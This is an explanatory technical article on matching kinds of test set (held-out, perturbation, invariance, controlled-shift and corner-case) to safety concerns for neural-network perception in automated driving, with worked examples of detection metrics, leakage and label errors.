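# Matching test sets to safety concerns for vision networks in automated driving

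## Safety concerns and test sets for driving vision

Automated vehicles get much of their information about their surroundings from cameras. Deep neural networks (DNNs), which learn from example images instead of following hand-written rules, locate cars, pedestrians, signs and lanes in the camera images. Engineers test such a network on images that people have already labelled with the right answers, and the results depend on which images they choose. A network that finds almost every pedestrian in ordinary daylight images may miss many of them in fog, at dusk, or when they are in wheelchairs. Safety engineers have listed the weaknesses behind such failures, which they call safety concerns, and they build special sets of test images to expose them.

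### What the network puts out and how testers score it

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which sensing, perception, planning and control follow one another. The perception module takes in camera images and outputs either a list of detected objects or a segmentation map, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or person. Each object in the list normally has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

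A vision network learns to recognize stop signs from annotated images, without anyone programming it to look for red octagons. Training adjusts its parameters to make the annotated answers as probable as possible given the images. According to *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), the network learns correlations between pixels and annotations, without any semantic or causal knowledge of what a stop sign is for. Its weak spots therefore may not be where a human driver would expect them.

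To score a detector, testers first measure how well the predicted box overlaps the box that a human annotator drew. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover to get the intersection over union (IoU). For example, a stop sign's annotated box might measure 40 by 40 pixels, and the predicted box might be the same size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes then share 32 × 40 = 1,280 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,280 = 1,920 pixels, so the IoU is about 0.67.

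Fields well outside driving use much the same conventions for turning overlaps into a score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the standard rule that a prediction is a true positive if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds a chosen threshold and its class is correct, and a false positive otherwise. An annotated object that no prediction matches is a false negative. Precision and recall are calculated from these counts.

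Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence cut-off for accepting a detection. A strict cut-off leaves few detections, most of them correct, but misses many objects. Lowering it finds more objects but also produces more false alarms. Varying the cut-off traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision (AP) for one class of object. The mean of the AP over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP), the figure that most papers on detection report.

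A reader of such a figure also needs to know which IoU threshold it uses. *TargetFinder* (2026), a paper on locating buttons and menus in desktop software, describes the two common variants: mAP@0.5 uses a threshold of 0.5, while mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The displaced stop-sign box above counts as correct under mAP@0.5, but under the stricter variant it passes at only four of the ten thresholds. The displacement hardly matters for braking at a junction, but it might matter for estimating distance from the box's size and position. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* that evaluation tools differ in their box formats and in how they implement the metrics, which alone can make comparisons between published scores misleading.

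### From a weakness in the network to a vehicle that does not stop

A score also needs a stated domain. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a driving system should work, such as road types, weather, region and time of day. A vehicle developed for motorways need not perform well on mountain tracks. The ODD describes conditions in words, but the network receives pixels. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that nobody can specify a scene pixel by pixel, because the possible combinations of light, texture, colour and shape are practically infinite. A description such as "urban roads in daylight" leaves most details of an image unspecified. Developers can use the ODD to plan where and when to record, but they must rely on varied real-world recording to supply the details it leaves out.

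Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. A perception network can cause an accident without malfunctioning in this sense, if its output is wrong. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses this under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard contains a model of cause and effect, and Abrecht and colleagues add their safety concerns at the start of the causal chain. One of their examples covers the whole chain.

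Suppose the training images contained no stop signs of a certain design. This gap is the safety concern. It leaves the trained network unable to recognise such signs, a functional insufficiency that is always present but has no effect on most drives. When the vehicle approaches a junction with such a sign, the sign is the triggering condition, the circumstance that activates the insufficiency. The network's list of objects then lacks the stop sign, a wrong output that ISO calls an output insufficiency. If nothing else in the vehicle compensates, the vehicle crosses the junction without stopping, which is the hazardous behaviour.

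A safety concern raises the probability of an accident indirectly, because the chain of events between them can break at several places. The network may happen to classify an unfamiliar sign correctly. It may also mistake the sign for another that also requires a stop, in which case, as Abrecht and colleagues note, the output is wrong but the behaviour is safe. In ISO's model, an output insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour either by itself or together with wrong outputs from other parts of the system, so a second sensor can also interrupt the sequence. Harm also requires crossing traffic and a failure to regain control in time.

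The model starts well before the missing sign because the same wrong output can have quite different causes. A network may miss a sign because the design is unfamiliar, because low sun has washed out the colour, or because someone has stuck on an adversarial patch, a printed pattern made to mislead networks. More training images of unfamiliar signs would do little against the patch. Abrecht and colleagues use a patch as their opening illustration. This is an awkward choice, since ISO 21448 expressly leaves cybersecurity threats to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and the unfamiliar sign fits the model better.

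Testing starts in the middle of this chain. A tester gives the network an image that may act as a triggering condition and records the output. The tester then has to work backwards to the concern that explains a failure, and forwards to what the vehicle would have done.

### Nine concerns, later fourteen

In 2020, Willers and colleagues, who worked on automated driving at the supplier Bosch, published a list of nine safety concerns. Abrecht and colleagues, a Bosch group with some of the same members, revised the list in 2024 after discussions with engineers and safety experts. Six of the nine concerns stayed much the same, and two were broadened. The remaining one, a broad concern that the data do not approximate the real world well, was split into four. With two new concerns, the revised list has fourteen. It groups them into four categories based on where a concern originates: the open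 world in which the vehicle drives, the data and their preparation, the characteristics of the network, and the way people analyse and evaluate the network. Nine of the fourteen directly concern how test sets are chosen and interpreted.

| Concern | Category (2024) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shift over time | Open world | The world changes after training: seasons, fashions, new vehicles, ageing sensors |
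| Domain mismatch | Data | Development images differ from those in operation, for instance because they come from another camera, another region or a simulator |
| Data bias | Data | Some people, objects or conditions are scarce in the data, and performance on them suffers |
| Leakage | Data | Information about the test images reaches the developers or the training process, and the test result comes out too good |
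| Label quality | Data | Wrong annotations teach the network errors and also distort the score |
| Brittleness | Network | A change that leaves the meaning of the scene the same causes a large change in the prediction |
| Unreliable confidence | Network | The confidence score does not match how often the network is right |
| Rare cases | Evaluation | The data contain too few unusual events to show how the network responds to them |
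| Safety-agnostic metrics | Evaluation | The score counts a dangerous miss and a harmless one alike |

The other five concerns are the limits on specifying the ODD, insufficient coverage of it, side effects of design choices during training, the incomprehensibility of the trained network, and misalignment between what developers intend, specify and obtain.

The 2024 paper renames unreliable confidence "uncertainty quantification challenges". The new name is broader and includes the need to distinguish noise in the image from gaps in what the network has learned, but the older name better describes what a test can measure, which is how well stated confidence matches observed accuracy. Domain mismatch and shift over time affect the network in the same way, since in both cases the incoming images differ from the training images. Abrecht and colleagues separate them because a developer can choose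 a different camera or record in another country, but cannot control what people start to ride. When electric scooters appeared, many data sets had no class for their riders, and a detector would generally have classified them as pedestrians.

Pavlitska and colleagues observe that no common taxonomy of network limitations exists, and they prefer an older set of five: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. Abrecht and colleagues answer that those five are properties a network lacks, while their own list gives the sources of the lack. This helps someone designing tests, because a source suggests what kind of image to collect. Still, the fourteen entries rest on the judgement of experienced engineers, and nobody has derived them from a count of failures on the road. Abrecht and colleagues also concede that the entries overlap.

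Another objection is that some of the listed concerns have little to do with neural networks. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers should separate open-world risks from those specific to AI, since no developer of an automated vehicle, with or without learned components, can foresee every situation. They count the large changes in output that a slight change in input can cause among the AI-specific risks. The 2024 categories partly address this objection. Abrecht and colleagues say that the open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated vehicle, and that only the data and network categories are specific to deep learning. The distinction matters to testers because a failure on an unusual scene may point to a fault in the network or to a situation that the designers of the whole vehicle never considered.

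### Five kinds of test set

Developers usually divide their annotated images into sets for training, tuning and final testing. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues (2021) reviewed testing methods for automated driving and concluded that testing on such a split is not enough, and that several diverse test sets with different purposes are needed. A single front-camera image can introduce these test sets. It shows a suburban junction in daylight, with a stop sign on the right and a pedestrian in a red coat about to cross.

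A held-out set is the usual test set in machine learning. Developers draw its images in the same way as the training images but keep the two sets separate.

To make a perturbation set, a tester copies an image several times and degrades each copy with a defined disturbance, such as blur, noise or haze, at a graded strength. For example, each disturbance could be applied in five steps, from barely visible to heavy. The objects stay in place, so the original annotations still apply.

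An invariance set would pair the image of the pedestrian in a red coat with an otherwise identical one in which the coat is blue. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, writes that a model is expected to give consistent results when its input changes slightly but the true answer does not. If the network detects the pedestrian in red but misses the one in blue, at least one output is wrong, and the comparison shows that the coat's colour affected the result.

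In a controlled-shift set, one named condition differs from the training data while the rest stays as constant as possible. For a network trained on daylight images, the set could show the same junction at night, from the same camera and with similar traffic. Unlike the blurred copy, this normally requires a new photograph, which always differs in other ways too.

A corner-case set contains images chosen because they are rare, unfamiliar or difficult. The suburban junction would not qualify, but a picture of the same place with a crossing guard in the road holding up a stop sign on a pole might well qualify.

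These kinds of test set can overlap. Mild blur does not change the correct output, so an image and its blurred copy could also form a pair in an invariance set. The kind of set depends on what the tester compares. With a perturbation set, the tester compares results as a disturbance gets stronger, while with an invariance set, the tester compares results between images that should receive the same answer.

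### What a held-out set allows one to infer

Of the five, only the held-out set is meant to estimate how often the network fails in ordinary use. The estimate assumes that the images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from the same underlying distribution and the choice of one does not influence the choice of another. If a network misses 1% of 10,000 stop signs that meet this condition, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so the miss rate in the population the signs came from is very probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. This inference can be made even when nobody knows how the network works internally.

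Willers and colleagues note that a test result carries over to the road only if the training images, the test images and the images the vehicle will later encounter are all independent samples from the same distribution. Driving data fit this condition poorly because cameras record sequences in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. As a result, 10,000 frames from a handful of drives contain far less information than 10,000 frames from separate encounters. If neighbouring frames fall on both sides of the split between training and test data, the network is tested on near copies of its training images, and this leakage makes it look better than it is. Willers and colleagues recommend recording test data on different days and at different places. Cityscapes, a public set of street scenes, keeps all images from a city in the same part of the split. Developers who reuse the same test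 set after every change also leak information, though more slowly, because they end up keeping the changes that happen to suit those images.

The special sets deliberately depart from i.i.d. sampling. They contain blur, night scenes or a crossing guard because someone chose to include them, so the failure rate on such a set does not estimate the failure rate on the road. For the same reason, Willers and colleagues see a problem in adding staged rare scenes to the held-out set, since the additions would distort the one estimate that set can provide.

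### How a good average hides the failures that matter

Even a perfectly drawn held-out set is flawed as safety evidence. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) attributes this flaw to averaging. The usual score weights every example equally, so rare scenes barely affect it. A network with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%, and the score doesn't show whether those errors are scattered or follow a pattern.

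Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 stop signs, 100 of them partly covered by branches or snow. The network finds 9,880 of the 9,900 clear signs and 20 of the 100 covered ones. Its overall recall is 99%, but its recall on covered signs is 20%. If a vehicle passes such a sign on its daily route, the failure will recur.

Ordinary evaluation also gives equal weight to errors in different contexts and to different kinds of error. Rostamzadeh and colleagues remark that the evaluation of a stop-sign detector ordinarily does not account for whether pedestrians or cyclists are also in the picture, although a missed sign is far worse when they are. An ordinary score also treats misclassifying a drinks can on the road the same as misclassifying a pedestrian.

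Standard detection scores can hide dangerous misses, as scenes from two papers on safety metrics show. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) examines a scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, in which a detector finds five of nine road users and raises no false alarms. Precision is 100% and recall is 56%, but neither number reflects that one of the missed road users is a cyclist with whom a collision would probably be fatal. The paper's proposed metric falls to 0 for this scene. In *EPSM* (2025), a vehicle approaches a junction while the detector misses a car coming from the left on a collision course. Over 28 frames, the proposed safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

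The scenes were chosen to demonstrate these metrics, so they show that such divergence happens but give little evidence of how often. *EPSM* itself reports that ordinary performance and safety agree closely in most scenarios. Averages can also overstate danger. Willers and colleagues note that a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres ahead is in no danger of hitting anyone, yet the miss counts in full.

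One remedy is to keep the test set and change the score. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates how necessary it is to perceive each pedestrian or cyclist, given the uncertainty about where that person will move next. Another remedy is to compute the ordinary score separately for slices of the held-out set, such as covered signs, which would have exposed the failure in the invented example. Both are worth doing, but they require a test set that already contains the relevant images. A hundred covered signs among 10,000 are enough to reveal a recall of 20%, but three are far too few to estimate recall reliably. If the test set contains no crossing guards, no weighting can show how the network handles one.

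## Choosing a test set for each safety concern

Collecting images of crossing guards takes time and money, so a team needs a safety concern that justifies choosing them over images of fog or wheelchair users. The team can name the concern, write it as a claim that a test could refute, and decide what kind of claim it is before choosing the test set. Sahu and Carlan (2024) observe in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that developers in practice use the metrics for which they already have tools or expertise. Teams may be tempted to choose data the same way, since a set they already own is always the cheapest to run.

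### From a concern to a claim

The statement that a network "is robust" can't be tested because it doesn't specify which images, which disturbance or how much loss would count. A testable claim specifies the images it covers, the change made to them, the property of the output that matters, the measure and the threshold. For brittleness in haze, the claim might be: "In daylight images of stop signs less than 50 metres away, haze that limits visibility to 200 metres lowers recall by no more than 5 percentage points." It must also define what counts as a detection when calculating recall, for example a reported stop sign with an IoU of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.5.

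Details such as the confidence cut-off can decide the result. Suppose haze lowers the network's confidence in a sign from 0.95 to 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, the network still detects the sign and recall does not change, but with a cut-off of 0.6, the same output counts as a miss.

The threshold is the hardest part to justify. Willers and colleagues concede that often nobody can derive analytically the value at which a network is safe, and they look to standardisation for agreed values. Sahu and Carlan assume that target values follow from the safety requirements of the whole system, which leaves the problem to whoever writes those requirements. The threshold should be written down before the test runs, because one chosen afterwards is likely to be one that the network has just passed.

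The threshold also has to allow for some errors. Conventional software is required to give the right output every time, but Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* that a learned component needs a probabilistic requirement, such as detecting stop signs correctly with a probability of 91%. They add a second number for the uncertainty of the test, for example 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is not below 95%. This statistical confidence in a test result is unrelated to the confidence score that a network attaches to a detection.

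### Existence, effect and rate claims

Claims about a network come in three kinds, and each needs different evidence. An existence claim is that a failure occurs. An effect claim is that a specified change alters performance, or alters it by no more than a stated amount. A rate claim is about how often failures occur in a specified population.

| Part of the claim | Existence | Effect | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
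| Images | Crossing guards holding up a stop sign | Daylight images of stop signs within 50 m | Stop signs within 50 m, anywhere in the ODD |
| Change | None | Haze that limits visibility to 200 m | None |
| Output property | Network reports the stop sign | Network reports the stop sign | Network reports the stop sign |
| Measure | Number of misses | Recall without haze minus recall with haze | Share of signs missed |
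| Threshold | One confirmed miss | At most 5 percentage points | At most 1%, with 95% statistical confidence |

One confirmed miss proves that the network can miss a crossing guard, but twenty images without a miss do not prove that it never will, since the next guard may wear a different uniform or hold the sign at an angle. The test doesn't require knowing how common crossing guards are, so a set of deliberately chosen images is good enough.

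To support an effect claim, the two groups of images being compared must be alike in everything except the named change, but they need not represent all driving. Perturbation and invariance sets come close to this because they show the same scene twice, whereas a controlled-shift set needs careful matching. The size of the effect applies only to the images in the test. For example, haze that lowers recall by 3 points on large, near signs may lower it by 30 points on distant ones.

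A rate claim needs a random sample from the population it covers. In *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, an overview from the supplier Continental, Schwalbe (2023) writes that evidence for a performance claim requires, among other things, correct metrics, statistical significance for that claim and representative test data. A crossing-guard set is unrepresentative by design. The population can be narrow, however. A random sample of stop signs met in fog supports a rate claim about stop signs in fog, but a claim about the whole ODD also requires knowing what share of stop signs the vehicle will meet in fog.

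Jöckel and colleagues similarly distinguish analysis, which looks for weak points so that developers can improve the model, from testing, which produces quantitative evidence on representative data. Existence claims belong to analysis and rate claims to testing, but effect claims fit neither well. The haze claim above, for example, sets a quantitative requirement, but a tester can check it on images that aren't representative of a wider set.

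### Published mappings from concerns to tests

Willers and colleagues match nine safety concerns with ten remedies, one of which is testing. Their table lists testing for four concerns: data that approximate the real world badly, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, unreliable confidence, and brittleness. They distinguish targeted tests, which address known problems, from randomly recorded field data, which can reveal unknown problems by chance. They assign targeted tests to the data distribution, rare situations and brittleness, and field data mainly to rare situations, with some benefit for brittleness. They don't explain how either kind of testing would address unreliable confidence. They describe calibration error as a measure of confidence but don't specify which images to apply it to, and they call it an open question how to determine whether a confidence measure is reliable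 in automated driving.

The 2021 review by Abrecht and colleagues partly fills this gap. Gauerhof (2024), one of its authors, reprints it in the dissertation *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*. The review describes eight test sets:

- a standard machine-learning test set
- a set for invariance across the domain, which relies on synthetic images
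- corner cases for the network
- corner cases for the whole driving system, run in a simulator
- known hazards to computer vision
- perturbed images
- a controlled shift, such as images from another camera
- image sequences for checking consistency over time

The review maps these sets to four of the nine concerns: incomprehensible behaviour, rare critical cases, unreliable confidence and brittleness. No single set covers all four, and the standard set covers none of them, although the review calls performance on the standard set the basis for any further analysis. It suggests handling shift over time through measures taken during operation, not with a test set.

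For unreliable confidence, the review recommends two sorts of images. The first are designed so that confidence should fall, such as images outside what the network knows. The second are images altered by a harmless transformation, which should leave confidence unchanged. Both checks are useful, but a network can pass them and still be badly calibrated. For example, if blur reduces accuracy from 95% to 60% and average confidence from 0.97 to 0.93, confidence falls as it should but ends up far too high for the network's accuracy.

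There is little evidence for these mappings. Both come from engineers at Bosch, and neither paper reports an experiment showing that a given set detects the concern beside it. The set numbers in the review's explanation do not always match those in its table, so its stated reasons are a safer guide than the individual marks. In the 2024 revision of the list of concerns, Abrecht and colleagues raise the underlying problem of concept validity, meaning that an evaluation should measure the concern it is meant to address. A practical check is to imagine two networks, one with the weakness and one without, and ask whether they would score differently on the proposed set.

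### A mapping for five kinds of set

The table below is this reference's own synthesis of the two published mappings. It merges the review's three corner-case sets into one kind and has no column for consistency over time. "Main" means that results on the set are directly relevant to the concern, "supporting" means that they add evidence but cannot settle it, and "none" means that they provide little or no evidence about it.

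| Concern | Held-out | Perturbation | Invariance | Controlled-shift | Corner-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | none | main | main | supporting | supporting |
| Domain mismatch | none | supporting | none | main | none |
| Shift over time | none | supporting | none | main | supporting |
| Data bias | supporting | none | supporting | main | supporting |
| Rare cases | supporting | none | none | none | main |
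| Unreliable confidence | supporting | supporting | none | supporting | supporting |

A perturbation or invariance set can test for brittleness because it contains both the original image and a changed version, which shows how the prediction responds to the change. The images in a held-out set are unrelated to one another, so a network may have an excellent score on them even if a smudge on the windscreen would make each correct answer wrong.

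Domain mismatch, shift over time and data bias all involve a condition that the training images lack or under-represent. A tester can name the condition (another camera, a later year, wheelchair users) and measure performance with and without it. Perturbed images help with domain mismatch and shift over time because added noise can imitate a different or ageing sensor. Even the best controlled-shift set cannot include changes that have not happened yet, so the review's preference for measures during operation is sensible. A test on older and newer images still gives some idea of how quickly performance declines.

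Slices of the held-out set are the easiest source of evidence about data bias if they contain enough images. An invariance set can add a comparison between images that differ only in a pedestrian's clothing or apparent age.

A held-out set can also help engineers study rare cases. They can stage only the situations they have thought of, but random recording may catch others, including ordinary-looking scenes that are hard for the network.

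A tester can check for unreliable confidence on any set with enough labelled images, by measuring calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A network may be well calibrated on familiar images but overconfident on unfamiliar ones, so the tester needs held-out images, images from a changed condition and corner cases. Unlike the review, the table does not assign invariance sets to this concern, because stable confidence is different from calibrated confidence. If a network's confidence jumps when a coat changes from red to blue, the network is brittle, but its confidence may still match its accuracy over many images. A network can also have the same wrong confidence for both coats.

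### Leakage and poor labels affect every set

Three of the nine concerns that bear on testing have no row in the table. Safety-agnostic metrics are a fault in the score, and a tester can apply a better score to any of the sets. Leakage and poor labels are faults in the test data or its use that can invalidate a result on any set, so a team has to rule them out before interpreting results. Willers and colleagues likewise address them through guidelines for dividing and labelling data rather than through testing.

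A team can't tell from a test image alone whether the network has already learned from it, so it has to look for leakage by comparing the test images with the training images. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes computing a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's appearance, and looking for similar fingerprints in the two sets. This should find neighbouring video frames, but it may well miss two drives down the same street in different light, so the team also needs to check the recording positions.

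Testing a network on streets it saw in training can greatly raise its score. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examined networks that draw a map of the surrounding road from the vehicle's sensor data. When training and evaluation no longer shared any places, average performance fell by more than 35 points of mAP on the public data set nuScenes and by more than 12 on Argoverse 2. A new split also changes the test images, so some of the fall could come from harder streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) gives stronger evidence, from driving models that also predict a map. With the usual split, these models drew road geometry that none of the cameras could see, including an intersection at the edge of the map. Two of the models use only the current camera frame, so they could not have remembered the intersection from a moment earlier, and the information must have come from training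 drives through the same place. A pedestrian detector probably gains less from familiar streets than a map network or a stop sign detector does, because pedestrians don't stay in one place.

Leakage distorts the special sets in less obvious ways. If a tester makes a perturbation set from training images, the score on the undisturbed originals is too high, and the drop after adding haze includes some loss of memorised detail. If the daylight half of a controlled-shift set comes from streets in the training data and the night half does not, the tester will attribute the effect of the new location to darkness. A corner-case set no longer tests unfamiliar scenes once developers have trained on it. For this reason, Jöckel and colleagues call for new test data whenever a model fails its test and developers build another model.

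Leakage does not always invalidate a comparison between networks. Abrecht and colleagues cite research in which repeatedly using the same test set made performance estimates unreliable but did not necessarily lead to choosing a worse model. Shared locations may distort such comparisons more. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* notes that the mapping study also re-examined earlier design choices and found that conclusions drawn from the old splits may be misleading.

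Label errors limit what a test can establish because they cannot be told apart from the network's errors in the score. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 objects annotated as stop signs are something else. A perfect network would correctly not detect them as stop signs and score a recall of 99%, so it would fail a requirement to miss no more than 0.5%. Label errors can also raise a network's score. If the annotators missed the same distant signs as the network, those misses are not counted.

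How much labelling errors matter depends on the claim. For an existence claim, someone can look at the image and confirm the failure. For an effect claim, the same wrong label appears in both conditions, so the error partly cancels out, unless the change itself makes the label wrong, as when haze hides the sign completely. Neither safeguard applies to a rate claim, which needs a labelling error rate well below the failure rate in question. Careful labelling is slow. The 2021 review reports that the detailed annotations in Cityscapes took more than an hour and a half per image on average.

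### Keeping rare cases out of the average

If a team adds difficult images to its held-out set so that one score covers everything, the score can change even though neither the network nor the road has. On the earlier held-out set, the network found 9,880 of 9,900 clear stop signs and 20 of 100 partly covered ones, for a recall of 99%. If the team adds 900 staged images of covered signs and the network finds 180 of them, recall on the mixed set falls to 10,080 / 10,900, or 92.5%.

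Besides lowering the score, the mixed set can lead the team to choose the wrong change. Suppose that after retraining with more covered signs, the network finds 80% of covered signs and 97.8% of clear ones, down from 99.8%. Recall on the mixed set rises to 96.2%, but recall on the original held-out set falls from 99% to 97.6%, and the vehicle now misses 238 signs in every 10,000 instead of 100. Such a trade is plausible, since Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on others. Whether it is worth making depends on where the misses occur, and the team needs both scores to judge that.

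Separate results can still yield an overall figure:

Overall recall = share of clear signs × recall on clear signs + share of covered signs × recall on covered signs

Before retraining, this gives 0.99 × 0.998 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.99. The 900 extra images make the 20% more precise without overstating how common covered signs are. The shares must come from representative recording, and the staged signs must resemble real ones. If the team covered its signs more heavily than snow and branches usually do, the 20% will be too low.

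Sahu and Carlan appear to recommend the opposite. They define a good test set as one that confronts the system with problematic inputs, and their procedure adds images to an existing set that make measured performance drop. In their stop-sign case, performance is measured by the false negative rate, the share of signs missed. This is a sensible way to search for defects, but the miss rate on the enlarged set then depends on how well the engineers searched as well as how well the network detects signs. The enlarged set also makes comparisons between networks unfair, because images kept because one network failed on them will tend to make a second network look better. Putting the new images in a separate set avoids both problems.

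### Two wrong matches

The first mistake is to use a held-out set for an effect claim. Suppose a team wants to know whether haze harms detection and compares the hazy and clear images it happens to have. In the clear images, the network finds 495 of 500 near signs and 425 of 500 distant ones. In the hazy images, it finds 89 of 95 near signs and 3 of 5 distant ones. Overall recall is 92% in both cases, so the team concludes that haze does no harm, even though recall is lower in haze for both near and distant signs.

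Recall has fallen from 99% to 94% on near signs and from 85% to 60% on distant ones, though the 60% figure comes from only five signs, too few to be reliable. The loss does not show in the overall result because the hazy images contain far fewer distant signs, perhaps because the annotators could not see them either. A perturbation set would have shown the same signs with and without haze.

The second mistake is to use a corner-case set to estimate how often a network fails overall. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, Hüger (2026) took 1,000 frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public collection of driving recordings, and ranked them by risk, using tags for conditions such as small pedestrians, crowds and people close to vehicles. Hüger then ran a small version of the YOLOv8 detector on the 200 highest-ranked frames and on 200 randomly chosen frames. Tagged frames in which the detector missed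 at least one pedestrian made up 98.5% of the highest-ranked set and 34.0% of the random set.

Much of the contrast between the risky and random frames comes from the definition of the measure. Only a tagged frame could count as a discovery, and 634 of the 1,000 frames had a risk score of zero, so at most about 37% of a random selection could be expected to count. The contrast therefore doesn't show that the detector fails almost every time in risky conditions, or that the selected frames are three times as hard. The detector actually missed a larger share of pedestrians in the random frames (95.5%) than in the risky ones (87.3%). Several of the tags relied on the detector's own output, which favoured frames in which it had already found someone.

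Hüger warns against treating these figures as unbiased estimates of robustness and recommends reporting how well the selected images cover each condition. The selected images include two night frames and none with glare, so the set leaves glare untested even if it is used only to search for failures.

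## Measuring brittleness with perturbed images

A perturbation set contains the same labelled images of signs with and without haze, so a tester can attribute any loss of recall to the haze. The tester also doesn't have to wait for fog or label the images again. However, a program generates the haze, so the network may respond to it differently than to real haze.

### Building the set

The camera and the ODD determine which disturbances belong in the set. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort disturbances in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor and its optics, in the software that turns sensor readings into a picture, or in the transfer of that picture to the rest of the system. For a front camera, these four groups suggest fog and rain, noise and poor focus, wrong colours and compression errors,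 and lost frames, respectively. The ODD narrows the environmental group, since a vehicle that will never drive in snow does not need a snow test. The other three groups depend mostly on the hardware.

Sorting disturbances by source helps prevent the common mistake of treating those that look alike as the same. Poor focus, movement during the exposure and smoothing by the camera's software all blur the picture, but movement blurs it in one direction, and poor focus affects near and distant objects differently. Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that copes with the standard artificial blur may still fail when the blur comes from motion or the lens.

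The tester then applies each disturbance at several strengths. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) gives a small example with Cityscapes street scenes. It uses three disturbances: motion blur, low light (a darker image with added noise) and a rectangle that hides part of the scene. Each comes in three strengths, so every original image has nine damaged copies.

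Perturbation strengths are most useful in units that also appear in the ODD. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog at three densities. Each density is an attenuation coefficient β, and an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its original contrast. If visibility is defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, it is about 3/β, so the three densities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

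| Visibility | Average precision | Share of clear-weather performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 36.4 | 100% |
| About 600 m | 30.2 | 83% |
| About 300 m | 25.1 | 69% |
| About 150 m | 18.7 | 51% |

These scores fall steadily as the perturbation gets stronger, without a sudden collapse. If the ODD excludes visibility below 300 metres, the last row doesn't count against the detector.

Most disturbances have no such natural unit, so testers number their strengths from 1 to 5. These numbers mean little outside the software that produced them. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level of the common disturbances changes an image, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher values mean a closer match to the original. At level 3, random noise gave 15.8 decibels and JPEG compression 26.7, so the noise caused roughly twelve times as much squared pixel error. The colour-saturation disturbance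 even changed images less at level 3 than at level 2.

However, disturbances with equal pixel error would not be equally hard for a network. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness changes alter almost every pixel but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, alters few pixels but hurts detection badly. A tester can therefore use pixel error to describe a disturbance but not to predict its effect on detection.

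The scale needs an upper limit, because a label is no longer fair once the object has disappeared from view. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, strengthened each disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last readable level as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This rule is reasonable, although a scene can remain readable after a distant pedestrian has vanished from it. Labels can also become inaccurate when a disturbance moves objects in the image. One standard disturbance stretches the image locally, and Becker and colleagues point out that the bounding boxes don't move with it, so part of the measured loss comes from misplaced labels.

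The network must not have trained on the disturbances used in the test, or the test measures how well it learned those particular disturbances. Michaelis and colleagues reserve fifteen disturbances for the final test and provide four others for development. *RESBev* (2026), which concerns networks that turn camera images into a view of the surroundings from above, reports results for disturbances both seen and unseen in training. Its method was trained on five disturbances, including fog and lost frames, and tested on those five plus five new ones, including snow and darkness.

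### From many scores to one

The present form of the method comes from image classification. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied fifteen disturbances at five strengths to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They called the result ImageNet-C, for "corruptions", and grouped the fifteen into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Since some disturbances are harder than others, they divided a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that served as a yardstick:

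Corruption error for one disturbance = sum of the network's error rates over the five strengths / sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five strengths

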